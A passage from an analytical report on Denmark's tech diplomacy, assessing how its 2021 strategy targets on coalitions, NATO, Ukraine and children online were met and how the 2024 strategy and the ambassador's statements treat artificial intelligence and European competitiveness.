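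The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action coalition on responsible technology* names the telecommunications companies Ericsson and Telia among the coalition's key participants. But Fejerskov and colleagues found that many participants had struggled to reach the technology sector, and that few companies set aside resources for the work. Some participants also thought the ambassador's office was too close to the industry. Fejerskov and colleagues describe the dilemma that the more readily companies agree with a proposed change, the less radical it is likely to be. A company whose income depends on personal data can help write a guide to good practice with little risk to that income.

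The project was also short of time and political support. One interviewee said they had needed "a year of preparation before a year of action". Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew attention elsewhere, and Danish political support fluctuated, which at times badly hurt the project's chances of getting results. Fejerskov and colleagues still thought the project had created partnerships that would probably not have become as close without it, and they urged Denmark to continue.

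At least two coalitions continued beyond 2023 in some form. The coalition on trustworthy information became a Freedom Online Coalition task force, which Denmark leads with the Netherlands and the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The partnership on gender-based online harassment was still active in May 2024, when it appeared in the programme for ITU's *Leveraging Multistakeholder Action to Combat TFGBV through the Global Partnership* (2024), a session at a UN technology conference. Denmark can take only part of the credit for this partnership. Whelan's *Global Partnership to End Online Violence Against Women Presents Opportunities* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden and South Korea alongside Denmark at the launch, and describes the partnership as a commitment from the American summit process.

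The Digital Democracy Initiative, a development programme, funded some of the same work. Denmark and the EU launched it in March 2023 with €11 million from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Promoting inclusive democracy in the digital age* (2023). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Digital Democracy Initiative* (2022) describes the programme's aim as helping local groups in restrictive countries use technology for civic work and protect themselves online.

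Target 14 was to strengthen civil society's digital resilience in developing countries. In *KPI 14*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists the elections coalition, cooperation with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the Copenhagen Pledge and the launch of Tech for Democracy itself. The pilot projects fit the target better. ActionAid Denmark ran workshops in Nigeria where young people from rural communities learned to use WhatsApp for political organising, and UNDP studied how its fact-checking platform, iVerify, functioned around the time of Kenya's election. But nobody appears to have measured whether the groups involved became more resilient.

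### The missing partnership on violence

Target 12 was far more ambitious. The ministry wanted NGOs, friendly countries and technology companies to work together to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide. It had good reason to want this, since UN investigators had found in 2018 that Facebook was a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya.

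The ministry did not get the monitoring of potential genocide that it wanted. In *KPI 12*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador points to the action coalitions but admits that none of them focuses on this, and that it has "not yet had the impact that was envisioned". It promises to expand its work but gives no plan or date. The coalitions on harassment and on women human rights defenders dealt with related abuse, mainly by documenting it and recommending better practice. Monitoring would need people who read the local languages every day and, ideally, data from inside the platforms, which would demand much more of the companies than attending meetings.

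### Defence and the rivalry between great powers

Targets 16 to 19 of the security pillar concern NATO, allies and hostile influence, and the last two, 20 and 21, concern children online. The Danish state depends on private companies in both areas, which otherwise have little in common. Companies own undersea cables and satellites, are often the first to detect a cyberattack, and decide what Danish children see on their phones.

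The defence targets followed from the strategy's view that technology is central to the rivalry between the United States and China. Liebetrau agreed in his 2021 article but argued that Denmark still had to decide how to respond. The United States was trying to keep its military lead through new technology, and China was combining civilian and military research to catch up. Private companies led much of the development in both countries, so armed forces needed to understand and work with them. European allies that fell behind might no longer be able to operate alongside American forces.

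Liebetrau thought this a particular problem for Denmark, which has limited resources but takes an unusually active part in military operations with its allies. Denmark had to choose technologies that fitted NATO's common plans and also solved practical problems for its own forces. He warned that without a programme of technological reform, the Danish military risked becoming cut off from its close allies.

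The four targets, which cover visits, discussions and cooperation with companies, barely address that choice. The foreign ministry does not buy equipment for the armed forces, so it could not have made the choice alone, but its contacts could have helped the people who had to. Liebetrau's article therefore exposes a gap between the strategy's assessment that technology was shifting the balance of power and the rather modest actions the ministry promised in response.

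Under target 16, the ministry promised a "structured collaboration" with the industry for NATO and the EU. *KPI 16*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, lists a briefing to NATO's innovation board, several meetings, and a visit to Silicon Valley by David van Weel, then the NATO assistant secretary general responsible for innovation. It doesn't explain what structure connected them. Target 17 was to host a high-level NATO visit to Silicon Valley. The office's *KPI 17* describes one by van Weel in March 2024, three months after the strategy ended. This may be the same visit that *KPI 16* lists.

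That entry also shows that the dates on the ministry's results can be unreliable. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists it under 28 September 2022, about 18 months before the visit. The ministry evidently updated the text without changing the date, so the results for target 16, also dated September 2022, may include later events.

### Who raised NATO's interest in technology

Engtoft Larsen told parliament in February 2024 that NATO had increased its focus on new technology at Denmark's instigation, and that this had paved the way for a NATO quantum accelerator in Denmark. Her claim also covers work from before the 2021 strategy.

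NATO's interest is older than the strategy. Liebetrau notes that the alliance presented a strategy for keeping its technological edge in 2018. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) gives the later steps:

- In December 2019, NATO's leaders agreed a plan for seven areas of technology, including AI and quantum technology.
- In June 2020, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg made innovation one of his priorities, and the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) began to take shape.
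- In February 2021, defence ministers endorsed a strategy on emerging technologies.
- In June 2021, the leaders agreed to launch DIANA.
- In April 2022, foreign ministers endorsed its charter.

The Danish strategy appeared in the same month as NATO's, too late to have prompted it. Danish diplomats might have pressed the matter privately between 2017 and 2020, as allies often do, but neither the speech nor the ministry's results include an example from those years.

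DIANA also covers much more than Denmark or quantum technology. It is a NATO agency that runs competitions for companies developing technology with both civilian and military uses, and supports them through a network that had 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024. Denmark obtained one of those accelerator sites and a test centre, both in Copenhagen. It is more plausible to credit Denmark with this smaller success than with bringing about the agency.

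In *Jens Stoltenbergs tale ved åbningen af NATO's nye kvantecenter i København*, NATO Secretary General Stoltenberg (2023) called Denmark "a driving force behind NATO's innovation agenda". He was speaking at the centre's opening beside the Danish prime minister, so generous praise was to be expected. He also praised Denmark as a European leader in quantum technology and recalled Niels Bohr. Copenhagen's long record in physics may explain the choice of site at least as well as diplomacy does, and Stoltenberg did not mention the tech ambassador.

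### Ukraine and hostile influence

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Under target 18, the diplomats then used the ministry's contacts to talk to technology and cybersecurity companies about protecting Ukraine from cyberattacks, and brought other Danish authorities into the discussion. They also included the industry in consultations in Copenhagen with the Nordic and Baltic countries and the United States.

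Target 19 was to contribute to cooperation with social media companies against "malign influence", such as foreign disinformation. In *KPI 19*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador describes closed meetings it organised with International Media Support, a Danish organisation that supports journalism in conflict zones. At these meetings, Ukrainian officials and civil society groups told large technology companies what they needed. According to Fejerskov and colleagues, the suggestions included working with local fact-checkers and setting up special centres to monitor platforms in high-risk areas.

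Fejerskov and colleagues say that companies then took concrete measures on monitoring and on amplifying credible voices, but do not name the companies or describe the measures in detail. The companies had their own reasons to act, since the war was in the news every day and governments across Europe were pressing them. Still, this is one of the better cases for tech diplomacy, because Ukrainians under attack needed to reach the right people at these companies quickly and Denmark already knew some of them.

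### Children online

The strategy's last two targets were about children. Target 20 was to contribute to dialogue between Danish authorities and the five social media platforms that young Danes use most. In *KPI 20*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador reports taking culture ministers Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen and Jakob Engel-Schmidt and digitalisation minister Marie Bjerre to meet platforms in Silicon Valley. It also says it helped solve several urgent cases in which online content threatened children's wellbeing.

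Those cases could be the most valuable work under the target. The ministry has good reason to protect the children's identities, but it could have given the number of cases, the platforms involved and how long the companies took to respond. For more about urgent risks and the protection of children, it refers readers to several targets, including target 4, which is about exports and investment, and target 5, the abandoned dialogue with unions and employers.

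Target 21 was to use Danish experience to contribute to international cooperation on protecting children. Danish children started using digital technology early, so other countries could learn from what had gone wrong as well as what had worked. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 21* lists conversations with other governments, meetings with platforms, and help for foreign colleagues who needed to reach company executives in an emergency. It does not describe a common standard or a change to a product.

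The Danish government has since turned to legislation. In November 2025 it reached a political agreement on 14 initiatives, including a national minimum age for some social media platforms, according to Better Internet for Kids' *DK Country Profile 2026* (2026). The planned age was 15, although some parents could give permission from 13, according to PBS News' *Denmark's government aims to ban access to social media for children*. Caroline Stage, the digital affairs minister, said 94 percent of Danish children under 13 had a profile on at least one platform. Many platforms already barred children that young from signing up, so the companies were still not enforcing their own age limits, whatever the diplomats had achieved in individual emergencies.

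## Artificial intelligence in the strategy and its successor

The headings of the 21 targets do not mention artificial intelligence (AI), and neither does Digital Watch's summary of the 2021 strategy. The ministry may have discussed AI elsewhere in the document, but it did not make AI a goal. The passages Liebetrau quotes refer only to technology in general, and the claim that AI and quantum technology could change how countries fight wars is his own.

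According to Digital Watch's *Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Denmark's ministries of finance and business had already published a national AI plan in March 2019 that covered ethics, research, business growth and public services. The foreign ministry could leave much of the subject to them. In her 2021 article, Engtoft Larsen cited AI as an example of a subject that needs both technical knowledge and a broad public conversation. She wrote that many Danes saw enormous potential in AI, provided that people used it responsibly and safely.

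The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador dealt with AI anyway, partly in its reports home. It writes that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material on request), quantum computing and biotechnology made these reports more necessary. Target 6 covered any "significant tech policy issues", so the diplomats could take up a new technology without changing the strategy.

The security pillar could also apply to AI. In the 2023 interview that Hendrix published, Engtoft Larsen explained this pillar in terms of dual-use technology, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. She wanted democratic governments and companies to design systems, such as facial recognition, that authoritarian states could not easily turn against civilians. According to Leonov, the 2021 strategy included a warning about authoritarian regimes using technology for surveillance and censorship, so it already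 covered AI used for those purposes.

Quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to calculate, measure or communicate, became a subject of diplomacy in the same period. Denmark reached a quantum agreement with the United States in 2022. Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it also took a leading role in shaping principles for cooperation among 13 countries.

### The ambassador's position after ChatGPT

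OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time Hendrix published the interview in April 2023, Italy had restricted ChatGPT, and Elon Musk and others in the industry had signed a letter calling for a moratorium. Engtoft Larsen thought it was a good time "to slow down a little bit", but did not call for a moratorium. The EU was still negotiating its AI law, which was bound to take time with 27 governments involved. She defended the slow pace because it lets citizens and civil society influence the result.

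Her caution depended on how AI was used. She had no objection to a company using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to save energy in its warehouse. She was much more careful about welfare benefits and legal decisions, where a mistake can deprive someone of income or liberty. For those, she wanted decisions that people can explain, human review, and perhaps several rounds of approval.

A government can do much of this on its own. A Danish authority does not need a Californian company's agreement to keep a chatbot from handling benefit claims, whereas most of the ambassador's other requests required such agreement.

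Courtney Radsch, who conducted the interview, doubted that there was enough time. Governments had not yet worked out how to regulate social media, and police were already arresting people because of mistaken facial recognition matches. Engtoft Larsen replied that people decide where to use AI, so of course they can regulate it. This is true, but it does not fully address Radsch's concern about time. Thousands of companies and public bodies were making those decisions separately, and the EU's AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024, with most of its obligations taking effect later.

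She also asked the companies to develop AI that needs less personal data, as part of her wider argument that a good service doesn't need much information about its users. For example, people could use a digital identity to show a website only whether they are over 18. Radsch pointed out that generative AI seemed to be moving in the opposite direction, because developers build it from vast amounts of material taken from the web. In her reply, Engtoft Larsen talked about caution but did not address this point. A company could collect very little data about a chatbot's users, as Denmark asked, and still train the chatbot on personal information about millions of other people.

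The ambassador wanted more data for small languages. Few others were likely to produce Danish data sets for training AI, so Denmark was publishing them itself, and she hoped generative AI could create artificial data for languages that lack enough text. She thought indigenous and minority communities should be paid for the data they supply. But she preferred that they run open-source systems on their own data rather than each bargain alone with a large company.

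Most of these positions apply the three pillars to a new technology. Small languages and privacy belong under responsibility, and public control over decisions about people's lives belongs under democracy. Her wish to temporarily keep a powerful technology out of some sectors went beyond the 21 targets. So did payment for training data, although it resembles the Danish demand that platforms pay news media.

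The one concrete plan Engtoft Larsen mentioned was for Denmark's digitalisation minister to visit Silicon Valley about a month later and tell AI developers what Danish politicians expected of them. It is unclear whether the developers agreed to anything.

### The statement to parliament

AI was much more prominent in Engtoft Larsen's case for tech diplomacy by the time she spoke to parliament's digital committee on 8 February 2024. In her remarks, published by Denmark's foreign ministry, she said the present period differs from earlier industrial revolutions in its speed, its scope and the people in charge.

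On speed, she said Meta took almost two decades to gain global influence, while nearly every country had to deal with ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. The comparison is loose because it compares a company's rise with the time governments took to react to a product. On scope, she argued that larger computers, better algorithms and biotechnology reinforce one another, so breakthroughs reach further into society.

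Her third point, about who pays for new technology, matters most for diplomacy. She said that fifty years ago public money often drove the large advances, as in the American moon programme. Now private companies make most of the investments, and the leading ones are outside the EU. A government that funds a technology can attach conditions to the money, but Denmark has no such leverage over the main AI developers. She told the committee that the companies were "10 steps ahead" (in translation).

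AI barely featured among the results she reported. She said that Danish diplomats worked in the UN for responsible AI and contributed to the government's own plans, but she described no resulting agreement or change. She presented AI, along with quantum technology, as a subject for the next strategy.

### What the 2024 strategy promises on AI

The ministry published that strategy in Danish in March 2024 and in English in May. It replaced the three pillars with four priorities:

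1. Geopolitical engagement with the technology industry.
2. Responsible governance of new and critical technologies.
3. Security policy cooperation on technology.
4. Global norms and partnerships.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark puts AI and quantum technology ahead of biotechnology, microchips and space technology, saying that both could disrupt many areas of society and that Denmark is strong in both. The claim of Danish strength is more convincing for quantum technology, where the ministry can point to leading research groups, the American agreement and NATO's accelerator. For AI it mainly points to how Denmark uses the technology in areas such as health, welfare and climate, but a country can be very good at using AI and still have little influence over the companies that develop it.

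In the chapter on AI, the ministry commits itself to:

- pursue Danish priorities and values in international forums and in dialogue with the leading AI companies, with the aim of cooperation on norms, rules and standards;
- help strengthen the EU's global influence on AI, together with other Danish ministries;
- improve Danish knowledge of how AI is developing abroad;
- make Denmark's own use of AI better known;
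- recruit an AI specialist who can explain the technology and what it means for foreign and security policy.

Of these, only the recruitment is easy to check. The ministry also writes that governments must address the short- and long-term "systemic risks" of AI, but it does not define them or explain what it would ask a company to do about them. Its examples are mostly familiar, such as personally targeted disinformation, threats to cybersecurity and the growing difficulty of telling true from false. In the security chapter, it adds that countries must protect AI against misuse and unauthorised transfer, which increases the demand for export controls and foreign investment screening.

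The plans for quantum technology are firmer than those for AI. The government's national quantum strategy had already set up an international quantum hub in the foreign ministry, with its own specialist, to arrange cooperation with other countries. AI was to get a specialist but no comparable unit.

The ministry also wanted partnerships with a few important technology countries outside the West, including Brazil, India and Kenya. Agreement on AI may be hard to reach, because people in different countries expect different things from it. In a 2022 Ipsos survey that the ministry reproduces, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 71 percent of Indians agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of respondents in the United States and 31 percent in France. Danish diplomats who argue for caution may therefore find less sympathy in Delhi than in Paris.

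### How the two strategies differ

| Subject | 2021 strategy | 2024 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No target names it | A lead technology, with its own chapter |
| Company responsibility | One of three pillars, with eight targets | A continuing aim of the dialogue with industry |
| European competitiveness | One target, on dialogue with 10 European companies | A separate aim, with a planned company forum and support for exports and investment |
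| Measurable targets | 21 numbered targets, six with a figure | No numbered targets |

In 2024 the ministry dropped the separate heading for company responsibility but explained more clearly what it meant by the term. Companies were to improve consumer rights and privacy, protect children, counter false information, support informed democratic debate, and be more open about their algorithms and the data behind them. The call for openness applies directly to AI developers, since outsiders often do not know what data a model was trained on. The ministry did not specify how much a company should disclose or to whom.

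The larger change concerns Europe, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark feared would gradually lose its influence over the rules if it did not also produce the technology. "It is not enough to be those who make the rules", the ministry writes. It reproduces a list of the world's 30 largest listed technology companies in February 2024, of which 22 are American and only three European (ASML, SAP and Arm). The Danish version, *En ansvarlig teknologisk fremtid for Danmark og verdenen* (2024), sets the goal that Europe become a technological *supermagt*, or superpower, while the English version uses the milder "leader".

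Engtoft Larsen used the stronger word in the Euronews article that Nordot carried. She argued that Europe still works as 27 separate markets, which encourages young companies to move to the United States. The ministry proposed to expand the EU's internal market, support joint research and reduce companies' burdens and costs. It also planned a forum for European technology companies and EU governments, which would continue the unfinished work of target 11.

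This is in tension with the ambassador's caution a year earlier, but does not contradict it, because a government can keep AI out of benefit decisions and still want European companies to build it. Requirements for human review, explanations and openness about data cost companies money, however, and may be among the burdens the industry most wants removed. The ministry does not explain which burdens it would remove and which it would defend.

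It is also unclear why the 2024 strategy dropped numbered targets. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador had earlier defended the 21 targets by arguing that public concern about technology obliged the diplomats to explain what they were doing. That argument applies at least as well to AI. Some of the 2024 commitments can still be checked, such as the annual retreat in Silicon Valley and the company forum. The strategy also mentions DKK 300 million (about €40 million) for the Digital Democracy Initiative in 2023–2026, part of which helps civil society groups use and handle AI, but the ministry set no goal for what the groups should be able to do as a result.

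### Whether Denmark can negotiate over AI

In the article that Nordot carried, Jovan Kurbalija objected that AI rules are for the EU to negotiate, not Denmark. The AI Act supports his objection for the most powerful systems, because the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce many of the rules for other AI systems. A company that receives a Danish request about its latest model can reply that the Commission already supervises it.

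The number of countries involved is also an argument against separate national efforts. According to a 2023 study by Kurbalija's organisation, DiploFoundation, 63 countries had a presence in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the EU's 27 members. If each of the 24 raised its own concerns about AI, a company could choose the government it found easiest to deal with.

His exception for cybersecurity is less clear-cut than he suggests. He attributes it to the EU's Lisbon Treaty, but the treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the EU has passed several cybersecurity laws.

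The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark agrees with much of this. In the 2024 strategy, it writes that setting the rules remains a political responsibility and that Denmark has most influence through a well-coordinated EU, but it adds that "critical and constructive dialogue must complement" Danish and European law. Engtoft Larsen likewise told parliament that the EU's laws were essential but that diplomatic dialogue was also necessary.

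Denmark can use dialogue to do some things that a law does not, such as persuade an AI developer to support Greenlandic or find out early what one plans to release. But the ministry also writes that talks with the leading companies should produce cooperation on "norms, rules and standards". It does not explain how Danish talks on AI rules would fit with the Commission's, so Kurbalija's objection still stands on this point.

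### The office's work on AI since 2024

The 2024 strategy still applied in mid-2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Current priorities*, a page online that June, states that the strategy "sets the direction" for Danish tech diplomacy. The Euronews article reported that the new priorities would run until 2026, so they may end soon, but the page gives neither an end date nor a successor. The page shortens the second priority to "Responsible Governance for AI and Quantum", which leaves out biotechnology and the other technologies that the strategy ranked lower.

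It is unclear who holds the post of ambassador in late 2026. Leonov, writing in early 2026, calls the current ambassador Mette Mølgaard, but the career he describes matches that of Engtoft Larsen, by then Engtoft Meldgaard, so he probably has the name wrong. *Lessons from Denmark* (2026), from Tekna, a Norwegian association of science and technology graduates, features Deputy Tech Ambassador Ditte Bjerregaard and offers Denmark's quantum strategy as inspiration for Norway's. The website of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador has a separate entry for the International Quantum Hub.

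*Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, lists AI governance first among the subjects that the diplomats deal with every day. The ministry says they raise issues with technology companies and share concerns, but it does not name an AI developer they have met or describe a request they have made. It highlights three figures, which concern Tech for Democracy, EU digital diplomacy and the yearly retreat, and none measures its work on AI.
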